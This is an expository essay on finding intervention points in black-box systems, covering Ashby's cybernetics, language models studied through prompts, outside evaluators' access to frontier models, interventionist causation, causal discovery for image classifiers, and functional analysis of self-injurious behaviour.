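# Intervention points in black-box systems: guiding manipulation by behaviour alone

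## What does it mean to study a system from outside?

A black box is a system that people study only through what they do to it (its inputs) and what it does in response (its outputs). Its inside may be sealed or secret, or it may be open to view but have too many parts, or workings too obscure, to help much. A system also counts as a black box if someone could open it but chooses to study it from outside.

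To get a different result from such a system, one needs to know which changes to the input will produce it. An intervention point is a feature of the input whose controlled change reliably alters the output over a stated range of conditions. A functional description states how the output depends on the intervention points, and under what conditions. The other way to understand a system is to look for its mechanism, the organised parts and activities inside it that produce the behaviour. The choice between these two approaches is a practical one for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers who have such a model can in principle read every number in it. But according to *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, in Quanta Magazine, the numbers are not an explanation and are a poor guide to how the model will respond to a new text.

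### A machine with input

The theory of the black box grew out of electrical engineering, and its classic treatment is *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. Ashby described an engineer who has to deduce what he can about the contents of a sealed box. He can apply any voltage to some terminals and watch what happens at others. Sometimes the box was real, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. A psychologist with a rat in a maze has the same problem, and so does a child who learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

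To say what an input is, Ashby started from a machine that has none. Such a machine has a set of states and a rule that gives each state exactly one successor. A machine with input has several rules, and something outside the machine selects which one is in force. His example has four states, a to d, and three rules:

| Present state | Next state under rule 1 | Next state under rule 2 | Next state under rule 3 |
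|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b | d |
| b | d | a | c |
| c | d | d | d |
| d | b | c | b |

A machine in state a moves to c when its switch is in position 1 and to b when the switch is in position 2. Ashby called the switch position the parameter, and it is the machine's input. "Change" can therefore mean that the machine changes state on its own under the current rule, or that the experimenter changes the rule by moving the switch. An input in this sense is a setting that selects how the machine behaves, and the output is whatever the experimenter has decided to watch.

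The investigator chooses which of a system's inputs and outputs to study. Every real system has an indefinitely large number of both, and for a living organism the inputs include every condition that directly affects it. An orderly investigation has to begin with a list, even a provisional one, of what to set and what to observe.

The experimenter then keeps a record of queries, each consisting of one input and the output it returns. Ashby held that everything an experimenter can learn about a black box, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, is a re-coding of this record. In one of his examples, the box has two input settings, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j, and the record has seventeen entries. The experimenter groups the entries by setting and output, and finds that whenever a combination repeats, the same output follows. Under α, for instance, h led to j all three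 times. He can now write down the box's rules except for what follows g under β, because g appeared only once, at the start, with the input at α. None of the rules he has found leads back to g, so he cannot use them to return to it and test β.

The repeats often disagree, and Ashby gave two remedies for this. One is to add variables to the list, as when a chemist gets erratic results until he accounts for traces of chloride. The other is to predict averages or probabilities instead of single outcomes. Nobody can say whether the next spin of a roulette wheel will come up red, but the probability of red is itself a variable, and a scientist can study it because it stays at about a half.

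### A language model as a black box

A language model processes text through a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, and stored numbers called weights determine what those operations do to the text. Training adjusts the weights, over trillions of attempts, to improve the model's predictions of the next word in a large body of writing. (Engineers also call the weights parameters, but Ashby uses that word for something the experimenter can set, and an ordinary user cannot set the weights.) The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text that someone gives it is the prompt. While processing a prompt, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and finally a probability for every token that might come next. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. It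 runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps. For a prompt x and a reply y with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

From outside, a language model is a function from a text to a probability distribution over replies. It fits the description of a machine with input fairly well. The text so far is the state, which changes on its own as the reply grows, and the prompt is the switch. The one exception is that a state can have more than one successor. The remedy is the same as for roulette, which is to describe the distribution instead of predicting single outcomes. The same prompt can produce different replies on different days while the distribution stays the same.

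Language models are easier to experiment on than rats in one respect. A rat that has learned something in an experiment cannot return to its untrained state, so the psychologist needs a new animal, whereas an experimenter can start afresh with a language model by opening a new conversation. This works only while the supplier leaves the model unchanged, which is one reason why *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) asks that outside testers keep access to a model after newer versions replace it. The paper also points out that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do. Anyone testing the model through a chat window is studying it together with any filters and standing instructions around it, and a refusal may come from any of these. For some purposes that combined system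 is the right one to study, but the experimenter should know whether she is testing it or the model alone.

### The refund assistant

A small invented case will serve for the rest of the discussion. A shop uses a language model to answer refund requests. A request may contain a receipt (R), a legal threat (L) and polite wording (P), and the output of interest is whether the reply grants the refund. The chance of a refund is 0.9 if the request contains a receipt or a legal threat or both, and 0.1 otherwise. Polite wording has no effect. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the eight possible cases are these:

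| Receipt (R) | Legal threat (L) | Polite wording (P) | Chance of refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The chance is 0.1 + 0.8 × max(R, L). The three features together make a switch with eight positions, but these produce only two distinct behaviours. In Ashby's account, the number of combinations is the maximum number of distinct behaviours, but a machine can have fewer, and a parameter can be present without having any effect, as P is here.

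The experimenter sees only the system's replies, not the table. If she sends the bare request 100 times, she should expect about ten refunds, and her estimate of the chance of a refund will have a standard error of three percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100). To fill in all eight rows with that precision, she needs 800 replies.

### Grades of access

How much work the table takes depends on what the supplier lets her see and set. So far she has seen only replies. Some suppliers also return the probability of each token in the reply, usually as a logarithm (a "log-probability"). She then learns more from each query, but she still does not get the probability of a refund directly, because the assistant can word a refund in countless ways and she would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

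It helps if she can also write the start of the reply herself. She can open with "Refund decision:", for example, and read off the probability that the next token is "approved". One query may then replace a hundred. But that probability may be different when the model writes its own opening, so she still has to check it against some replies the model writes from the start.

The next grade of access lets the tester read the model's written reasoning, the "chain of thought" that many current models produce before they answer. Charnock and colleagues note that this can help her tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But the reasoning is more text from the same model, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. The last grade is possession of the weights, which lets her record the activations, alter them while the model runs, or retrain the model.

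Charnock and colleagues sort these grades into three classes. Black-box access means queries and replies, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, in which they include log-probabilities as well as activations. White-box access means access to everything. These classes follow the usual practice in the field, and developers have a commercial reason to restrict log-probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture. For questions of method, however, output probabilities and written reasoning should count as outputs, so an experimenter is still studying a black box until she uses activations or weights.

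Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights, and so have the last grade of access to it. For the leading companies' closed models, the public has only the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, were often limited to black-box access and to days of testing rather than weeks. Two of them, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, letting it test internal models and see their chains of thought.

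In September 2026, two of these companies promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company on 12 September to having evaluators work inside it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Anthropic took its first large step on 15 October. According to Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits, although Clubic reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it.

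OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data, and Goodfire's researchers are to analyse model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. That seems fair, since OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs, and employees usually have broader access. This access covers only a handful of organisations, on terms the companies agreed to voluntarily. Other researchers, customers and competitors have to work out what influences a closed model from its behaviour.

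### Behavioural and mechanistic interpretability

Researchers who have a model's weights can still choose to study it from outside, and many do. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare this approach to behaviourism, which studied stimuli and responses, and compare the study of a model's internals to the later psychology of mental representations. They regard the two approaches as complementary. They use "black box" more broadly than the definition above, for any model whose operations a person cannot readily interpret by inspecting it, so a model can be a black box even to someone who has all its weights.

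*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, formally defines behavioural and mechanistic interpretability. It treats a model as a function f_θ from inputs X to outputs Y, where θ stands for the weights. Behavioural interpretability studies the model through pairs (x, f_θ(x)), with x drawn from a finite test set D inside X. Mechanistic interpretability examines the internal computations, the activations and the weights that produce them, in relation to the model's behaviour. The survey adds its own requirement that mechanistic work intervene on the internals, for instance by disabling a component or replacing its activations, so that it can support causal claims. Behavioural work is fast and takes few resources, because it only requires running the model and comparing outputs. Mechanistic work takes more computing and far more of a researcher's time,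 and it requires access that outsiders often lack.

Barez and colleagues also place the methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal, with behavioural evaluation at the correlational end and mechanistic analysis at the causal end. That placement suits a benchmark, where someone runs a fixed list of questions and counts the right answers, but it does not suit the experiment with the refund assistant. The experimenter takes a request without a receipt or a threat, adds a receipt, keeps everything else the same, and sees refunds go from about one in ten to about nine in ten. This is a causal result, because she intervened on the input and changed only the receipt. Barez and colleagues themselves accept that removing a feature of the input can test a causal claim about that feature. Looking inside a model is different from intervening, since a researcher can watch activations without changing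 anything. The refund experimenter has intervened without looking inside, so she has learned nothing about how the receipt leads to a refund within the model.

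## When is a feature of the input an intervention point?

Changing only one feature of a text is hard, because almost any edit alters more than one thing. The philosopher James Woodward set out what a clean change requires in *Making Things Happen* (2003), the main statement of interventionism. This view of causation holds that X causes Y if it is possible, at least in principle, to change Y by intervening on X, so it depends on what counts as intervening.

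### What counts as an intervention

Deliberately changing X is not enough to show what X affects, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrate. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. If an experimenter moves the barometer's needle by hand but sets it according to the air pressure, its position will still correlate with storms, although it has no effect on the weather. In the other case, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug. She does change whether they take it, but they recover faster because of the placebo effect.

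Woodward's definition excludes both cases. Call the feature X, the output Y and the experimenter's act I. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I alone sets the value of X;
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
3. nothing that affects Y by such a route is also a cause of I;
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

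Someone experimenting on a language model can easily set the feature, since she writes the prompt, but it is harder to avoid changing anything else that matters. If she adds a legal threat by pasting in a paragraph that also quotes the order number, a rise in refunds may come from the order number. Her choice of edits must also not depend on the output or on anything else that influences it. If the assistant is generous about faulty goods, and she adds threats only to requests about faulty goods, she will attribute to the threats refunds that were due to the faults. If the bare request gets a refund 10% of the time, and she tries a useless phrase on it up to ten times, keeping the phrase as soon as she sees a refund, she has a 65% chance of keeping it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). She can avoid both mistakes by randomly choosing which requests get the feature and fixing the number of queries in advance.

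Woodward's conditions mention causes, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms, and critics have called such theories circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that checking an intervention requires knowing about other causal relations, but not the one being tested. The experimenter needs to know whether order numbers affect refunds before she can learn whether threats do. Her confidence that a feature is an intervention point therefore depends partly on what she knows, or assumes, about other features.

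### The average effect and the word "reliably"

Take a set of n requests, and write each request xᵢ in two versions that differ only in whether they contain a feature F. If p is the chance of a refund, the average effect of F over the set is

average effect = (1/n) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ with F) − p(xᵢ without F)].

In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is E[Y | do(F = 1)] − E[Y | do(F = 0)], where E is the expected value and "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed.

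The legal threat raises the chance of a refund by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, when there is no receipt, and leaves it at 0.9 when there is one. This is an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If a fraction r of requests include receipts, the threat's average effect is 0.8 × (1 − r). The same assistant would therefore show an average effect of 0.4 at a shop where half of the requests include receipts and 0.08 at a shop where nine in ten do.

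An experimenter at the shop with many receipts could easily miss the effect. If she tests 100 random requests with a threat and 100 without, and nobody else makes threats, she should expect about 90 refunds with the threat and 82 without, and the standard error of that difference is nearly five percentage points. If she tests only requests without receipts, she should expect 90 refunds with the threat and 10 without.

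An average effect cannot by itself show that a feature reliably alters the output. A feature that adds 0.4 to every request has an average effect of 0.4, but so does one that adds 0.8 to half of the requests and nothing to the rest. A feature that helped half of the requests and harmed the other half equally would have an average effect of zero, yet it would be very useful to anyone who could tell the two halves apart. "Reliably" has to mean that the effect keeps its direction, and roughly its size, throughout the stated range of conditions. By that standard, the legal threat is an intervention point for requests without receipts but not for requests with them. The claim that it is an intervention point for refund requests in general is too loose to act on.

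Interventionism sets a much weaker requirement for being a cause. Franklin-Hall (2014) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that X counts as a cause of Y even if only one sort of intervention on X changes Y, and only in one background condition. The legal threat would therefore count as a cause even at a shop where 999 in 1,000 requests came with a receipt.

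A single successful change is also weak evidence about how a system behaves. Suppose a bank's algorithm declines a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and the bank tells him that he would have got it with $35,000. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, note that this could be true of quite different systems. His salary might have made no difference until it reached $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They argue that the bank should also give him an equation relating the decision to its causes. For the refund assistant, that equation is 0.1 + 0.8 × max(R, L), and anyone who has it can work out the average effect of a threat at any shop.

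Such an equation also needs checking against the system. White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, fits an equation to a system's behaviour near one case and reports the error. In their example, a neural network gave one person a 0.26 chance of earning over $50,000. When they changed the person's record to "married", the network's estimate rose to 0.57, but the equation had predicted 0.61.

### Stability, specificity and proportionality

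Some features that affect the output are much better intervention points than others. Woodward later described three ways in which causes differ: stability, specificity and proportionality.

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it would still hold if background conditions changed. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* introduces the idea with the example of a racist society that denies education to people with dark skin. Genes for dark skin would affect whether someone there can read, but only while the policy lasted. The refund assistant responds to a legal threat in the same way whether the request is polite or rude, but it stops responding to the threat when the customer encloses a receipt. It might also stop if the supplier updates the model or the shop rewrites its standing instructions, and the experimenter can find out only by testing under those conditions.

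Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo argue that "stability" covers two distinct virtues of causal claims, breadth and guidance. Roughly, a claim has breadth if it holds in many circumstances, and it gives guidance if people can learn from it which circumstances it holds in. "A legal threat works when there is no receipt" is a narrow claim, but a customer who reads it knows when such a threat works.

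Specificity has two senses. In one, a cause is specific if it has many possible values and each leads to a different value of the effect, as when a change in the sequence of a gene changes the sequence of the RNA copied from it. A legal threat is not specific in this sense, because it only switches the chance of a refund between two levels. If the assistant pays whatever sum the customer names, that sum is a specific cause, and the customer can use it to set the exact payment.

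In the other sense, a cause is specific if it has few effects besides the one of interest. A legal threat might also change the tone of the reply, or make the assistant pass the case to a manager, and then nobody could use it to change only the refund. Having many effects can also be a reason to act on a cause. Smoking has many effects, nearly all of them bad, and Woodward counts that as a strong reason to act on it.

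Proportionality requires the description of a cause to include what makes a difference to the effect and leave out what does not. In an example from *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a 32-pound picture falls from a hook that can support 20 pounds. It falls because it weighs more than 20 pounds, and its exact weight does not matter.

Suppose the refund experimenter has tested only the sentence "I will take you to the small claims court" and reports that sentence as the intervention point. Her description is too narrow if mentioning a lawyer works equally well. If she reports instead that "threats" work, but the assistant ignores threats of a bad review, that description is too broad. To find the right level of generality, she has to test similar messages and find both some that work and some that don't.

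### One edit, several features

In an example that goes back to John Locke, pounding an almond changes its colour. Pounding also changes many of the almond's other properties, so it would be a poor way to study what the colour does. Many edits to a text have the same fault.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) observe in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that an image classifier's output is a function of the pixels, so no outside factor can confound the relation between the two. The same is true of a whole prompt and the distribution of replies to it. Attributing a change in the output to one feature of the text is harder, because all the features consist of the same words and changing one can change others.

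Making a request more polite usually makes it longer. Suppose an assistant ignores politeness but grants 50% of refund requests over 50 words long and 30% of shorter ones. An experimenter adds two courteous sentences to a batch of short requests, which takes half of them past 50 words. Refunds rise by ten percentage points, and she concludes that politeness caused the increase. She could discover the mistake by adding two neutral sentences of the same length to the original requests, because refunds would again rise by ten points. Or she could make the requests polite by replacing words instead of adding them. Neutral sentences add content of their own, and polite requests kept to the original length may sound abrupt. But because the two controls have different flaws, agreement between them is better evidence than either result alone, and statistical corrections can remove part of the remaining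 error.

Some features cannot be varied independently, even in principle. Franklin-Hall calls two variables distinct if every combination of their values is possible. A car cannot travel at 50 mph without exceeding 30 mph, so "at 50" and "over 30" are two descriptions of the same thing. Similarly, a request cannot contain a threat to sue without containing a legal threat. It therefore makes no sense to ask what a threat to sue adds without a legal threat, and a list of features for testing should not contain both.

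The experimenter types particular words, but she wants to make a claim about politeness, which can be expressed in countless ways. Under interventionism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about what would happen if X took some value is most naturally true only if every intervention that gives X that value, in the relevant circumstances, has the stated result. In its example, Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5. It is then false that Y would be 3 if X were between 1 and 3, even if X is currently 1.5. By the same reasoning, if "please" brings refunds and "I would be most grateful" does not, the experimenter has found an effect of "please" and not of politeness.

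Few claims about language models would hold in such a strict form. A sensible substitute is to average the results over many polite wordings and report how much they vary. It helps if the people who write the wordings do not know the hypothesis, and if other people confirm that they find the wordings polite.

### The choice of variables

So far, the experimenter has chosen the features. Interventionism counts anything that can take at least two values as a variable, and Franklin-Hall argues that it therefore gives no way to tell which variables are good ones. Her example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Most people would say that it pecked because the target was red, and that "because it was scarlet" is a worse explanation. Proportionality favours the red explanation only if the alternative to scarlet is "not scarlet". If the alternative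 is cyan, the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the scarlet explanation is as proportional as the red one.

One repair is to require that the variable cover all the ways in which the effect could come about. This favours red over scarlet, but it also favours "a red target, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electric current in the cerebellum" over red. Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability as well would not exclude this longer variable. It does depend on more background conditions, since the pigeon needs light to see the red target, for example, and may need moving air to smell the food. But one can write these conditions into the variable itself ("a red target in good light, or food in moving air, or ..."). Nothing in the background can then upset the relationship, but we learn little from the explanation about why this pigeon pecked.

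The refund assistant has a variable like this. Let G be 1 if the request contains a receipt or a legal threat, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a refund is then 0.1 + 0.8 × G. The effect of G is 0.8 at every shop, however many customers have receipts, and the interaction disappears. G is better than R or L on stability and proportionality. But one can set G to 1 only by adding a receipt or a threat. These are different actions, and a customer who has lost his receipt can honestly add only the threat.

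Franklin-Hall mentions two possible solutions. The metaphysical one is to allow only variables that pick out "natural" properties. She is wary of it because philosophers would probably have to learn which properties are natural by looking at the ones scientists already use. The pragmatic one, which the philosopher John Campbell favors, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. He calls these control variables.

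Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, thinks interventionism needs no outside help. On Woodward's account, the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red or food or a tickle" does this badly because it does not specify which factor to alter, as does "scarlet as opposed to cyan" because it leaves out every other colour. Blanchard also reports that Woodward has since relaxed his definition of proportionality, following an objection by Shapiro and Sober. In their example, Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be odd to insist that "X was 3 or 22" explains the 6 better than "X was 3" does. The revised definition no longer counts extra detail like that in "X was 3" as a fault.

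Whoever is right about explanation, Campbell's answer is good enough for someone who wants to manipulate a system, since she has no use for a feature she cannot set. It makes intervention points relative to the user. The shop can rewrite the assistant's standing instructions but the customer cannot, so they should work from different lists. That still leaves countless features that a customer could set. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* expresses doubt that anyone will ever find a recipe for selecting cause variables, and in practice experimenters combine guesswork with systematic search.

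### Finding the causes of a classifier's output

Sani and colleagues take their list of features from experts in the subject. They want to know which features of an image make a difference to a classifier's output, and they criticise the usual measures of "feature importance" as purely associational. Such a measure ranks a feature highly if it is correlated with the output, even if changing the feature would not change the output. Suppose that none of the shop's customers make legal threats, and that 80% of polite customers enclose a receipt but only 20% of the others do. Polite requests will succeed 74% of the time and the others 26%, so politeness will look very important, but a customer would gain nothing by adding polite words. Association also runs in both directions, while explanation does not. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse.

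Their alternative starts with images that people have labelled with features such as wing shape, together with the classifier's output for each image. An algorithm called FCI begins with a graph that links every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are statistically independent after accounting for some of the others. It then uses the remaining pattern to infer the direction of the causal arrows where it can. The only assumption the researchers build in beforehand is that the output cannot cause the features. In the finished graph, a plain arrow from a feature to the output means that the feature is a cause, and a two-headed arrow means that an unmeasured variable affects both. A small circle at the tail of an arrow means that the feature may be a cause, but the data cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

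The researchers first tried this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a certain response more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the response, but circles made rectangles more common. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels, then left circles off the list of features they gave FCI. FCI still identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output, and it correctly attributed the association with rectangles to something missing from the list. This is encouraging because real lists will usually be incomplete.

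The graph is less informative about how to manipulate the network. The network was right 81% of the time, and the simulation's equations imply that no classifier could do much better. A classifier can reach that figure by predicting a response whenever the image contains a vertical bar or a circle. If the network learned this rule, it works like the refund assistant, and adding a vertical bar to an image that already has a circle does nothing. An arrow in the graph means that the feature makes a difference in some circumstances, but it doesn't show the average effect or how the features interact.

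Sani and colleagues then analysed two classifiers of real images. The first sorted birds into nine groups. When they repeated the analysis on 50 resampled datasets, wing shape and wing pattern came out most consistently as causes of its output. The second detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and was trained and tested on only 239 images. The likely causes of its output were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs, all of which matter clinically. Nobody knows the true causes for either classifier, and the researchers, who claim no expertise in birds or lungs, could only judge the results plausible. They did not alter any of the images, but they suggest doing so as a check once it is possible to make realistic X-rays with and without a given finding.

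They also compared their results with those of LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that highlight the parts of an image that count for or against a prediction. Both tools highlighted areas of the bird. But a wing's shape and pattern occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted wing does not show which of them mattered. LIME alters parts of the input and runs the model again, which is why White and d'Avila Garcez treat its equations as causal. Its problem here comes more from the choice of features than from reliance on association.

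Sani and colleagues describe two cases in which people did change the image. In the first, researchers gave a commercial network the same pictures of skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting significantly affected how likely the network was to classify a lesion as cancerous. In the second, users of Google's image-labelling service found that it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. After someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". Google apologised and revised the system, but denied that there was evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. The skin-lesion result is stronger because it compares a set of images with and without one change. The hand result comes from a single picture, and the crude recolouring may have altered more than the colour of the skin.

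## Can observation alone show where to intervene?

The cheapest way to look for intervention points is to read the records that a system already leaves behind. The shop with the refund assistant keeps a log of every request and reply, and anyone can search it without running a single test. Politeness has no effect on this assistant, but it can look important in such a log if polite customers enclose receipts more often. Suppose 80 out of 100 polite customers attached receipts, 30 out of 100 impolite ones did, and nobody made a legal threat. The expected refunds are these:

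| | Polite customers | Impolite customers |
|---|---|---|
| With a receipt | 72 of 80 | 27 of 30 |
| Without a receipt | 2 of 20 | 7 of 70 |
| All | 74 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

Polite customers got refunds more than twice as often overall, but politeness makes no difference within either of the first two rows.

Someone who has the whole table can discover this without an experiment. She compares polite and impolite customers within each row, then weights the rows by how common they are. Receipts came with 110 of the 200 requests, so

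p(refund | do(polite)) = 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.54,

and the sum for impolite requests is identical. Statisticians call this adjustment, and it works only if the log records the receipts. If the shop saves the text of each message but not the attachments, she has only the bottom row, and no amount of analysis will correct it. She also has to assume that polite customers don't differ in some other way that affects refunds, and the log can't tell her whether that is true.

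Records can also hide an intervention point. Suppose 100 customers without receipts all threaten to sue, and 90 of them get refunds. Another 100 customers make no threat, but 95 of them have receipts, and 86 of the 100 get refunds. Threatening to sue appears to raise the refund rate by four percentage points, but it raised the rate by 80 points among the customers who did it, since only 10 of them would have got refunds otherwise.

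These numbers are invented, and observation might work better on real records. The way to find out is to study the same systems by observation and by experiment and compare the results. Applied behaviour analysts, who use the principles of learning to change behaviour that causes problems in people's lives, have done this most directly.

### An experiment on self-injury

Some people with developmental disabilities hit themselves, bite themselves or bang their heads. Behaviour analysts treat this as learned behaviour that persists because of reinforcers, which are consequences that make a behaviour more likely. Two children may bang their heads in the same way, one because adults then come over and comfort him, the other because his teacher then stops the lesson.

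Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues (1994), in *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury*, a reprint of a paper from 1982, described a way to tell such cases apart. They put nine people through brief, repeated sessions that differed in whether there were toys, how much the experimenter demanded, and when he gave attention. This became the model for experimental functional analysis, in which the analyst changes the circumstances to find out what controls a behaviour. The version now in common use has four conditions, which Wightman, Julio and Virués-Ortega (2014), in *Advances in the indirect, descriptive, and experimental approaches to the functional analysis*, describe as follows:

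| Condition | What the therapist arranges | What follows the problem behaviour | What a high rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ignores the person | Expressions of concern and brief physical contact | Attention is the reinforcer |
| Demand | Prompts the person to do disliked tasks | The tasks stop for 30 seconds | Escape is the reinforcer |
| Alone | Leaves the person in a bare room | No response from anyone | The sensation is the reinforcer |
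| Play | Gives favourite items, and attention every 30 seconds | No special response | None: this is the control, and the rate should be low |

The therapist alternates the conditions in sessions of five or ten minutes and compares the rates. All the comparisons are within one person, so the result is about what controls that person's behaviour rather than an average patient's.

In the original study, six of the nine people injured themselves consistently more in one particular condition. Later analyses gave clear results more often. Iwata, Pace and colleagues (1994) summarised 152 of them in *The functions of self-injurious behavior*. Escape from demands maintained the behaviour in 38% of cases, attention or access to food or objects in 26%, and sensation in another 26%. Another 5% had several controlling conditions, and 5% were uninterpretable. A therapist who assumed the most common cause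 for every patient would have been wrong about most of them. Wightman and colleagues cite a later summary of 988 cases, which also covered other problem behaviours, in which 92% gave a clear result. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, since researchers have less reason to publish unclear analyses.

A clear result could still be a wrong one. The attention condition differs from the play condition in more than attention, because the play condition also supplies favourite items. The test can even create what it is meant to detect. Some analysts add a condition in which the therapist takes away a favourite item and returns it when the problem behaviour occurs. Wightman and colleagues advise using it only when caregivers already suspect that cause, because it tends to give false positives. Presumably some people learn during the test that hitting themselves gets the item back. (With a language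 model, a fresh conversation for each test reduces this danger.)

The best way to check an analysis of behaviour is to test whether treatment works when it matches the result. Iwata, Pace, Cowdery and Miltenberger did this in *What Makes Extinction Work* (1994) with three children who banged their heads. Experimental analysis had identified the reinforcer as attention for the first child, escape for the second and sensation for the third. Extinction means withholding the reinforcer, so each child needed a different procedure. The researchers tried at least two of the procedures on each child, and head-banging fell only when they withheld the reinforcer that the analysis had identified. The sample was small, but each child served as his or her own control.

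Wightman and colleagues add that comparative studies favour treatments based on an experimental analysis over treatments chosen without one. This is weaker evidence if the therapists who ran an analysis were also more careful in other ways. Still, it makes sense that an analysis would help. If a child bangs his head to get out of lessons, the reinforcer is escape. Ignoring him doesn't remove that reinforcer, and it provides escape if he is left alone with his work undone.

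### Watching the same people

In a descriptive analysis, observers record the behaviour and its circumstances in the person's normal surroundings and change nothing. American schools often use this method. A 1997 law requires them to assess what drives a pupil's problem behaviour but doesn't specify how. *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Descriptive Analyses* (Brosh, 2011) cites a review of the guidance that 41 states gave to educators. The guidance focused on direct observation in 36 states and included experiments in only 11.

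Observers usually turn their notes into conditional probabilities. If a teacher withdraws an instruction after eight out of ten outbursts, the probability of escape given an outburst is 0.8, and escape becomes the leading hypothesis for why the outbursts happen.

Thompson and Iwata (2007) carried out both kinds of analysis on the same 12 people. According to Brosh, the results were similar for only three of them. Brosh also reports three smaller studies, in which the two methods agreed for one person out of six (Lerman and Iwata), one out of four (Hall), and two out of three (Martens and colleagues). Across all four studies, the methods agreed for seven people out of 25.

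In another tally, Wightman and colleagues found agreement in three of 27 cases (11%). This seems too low, since three of the five studies they drew on already contain five matches by Brosh's count. The largest review, *A systematic review of the correspondence between descriptive assessment and functional analysis* by Contreras, Tate and colleagues, examined 48 studies and found an exact match in 50% of comparisons. That is better than guessing among four or five possible causes, but half of the patients would still start treatment with an incomplete or mistaken account of what controls their behaviour.

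Attention is a frequent source of error. Most adults who see someone hit himself will go to him or say something, so attention follows self-injury very often, whatever is maintaining it, and an observer can easily mistake it for the reinforcer. Observation can also miss a real reinforcer. In daily life a behaviour may be reinforced only occasionally, which can be enough to keep it going, but the probability of the reinforcer given the behaviour will be low and the observer will overlook it.

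Researchers have tried to fix this by comparing probabilities. Vollmer and colleagues compared the probability of an event after the behaviour with its probability at any time. If a teacher is attending to a pupil in 80% of all intervals, then attention after 80% of outbursts doesn't show that outbursts draw attention. Martens and colleagues similarly compared times when the behaviour had occurred with times when it had not. Both methods remove coincidences, but neither can distinguish a reinforcer from a mere reaction. If an adult comes running only when a child is hurt, the adult's attention will pass both tests, whether or not the child cares about it.

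Brosh tried three such methods on observations of three participants. For each participant, at least two of the methods gave the same answer, but all three used the same notes, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer was right. Brosh then based treatments on the answers, which produced an effective treatment for only one participant.

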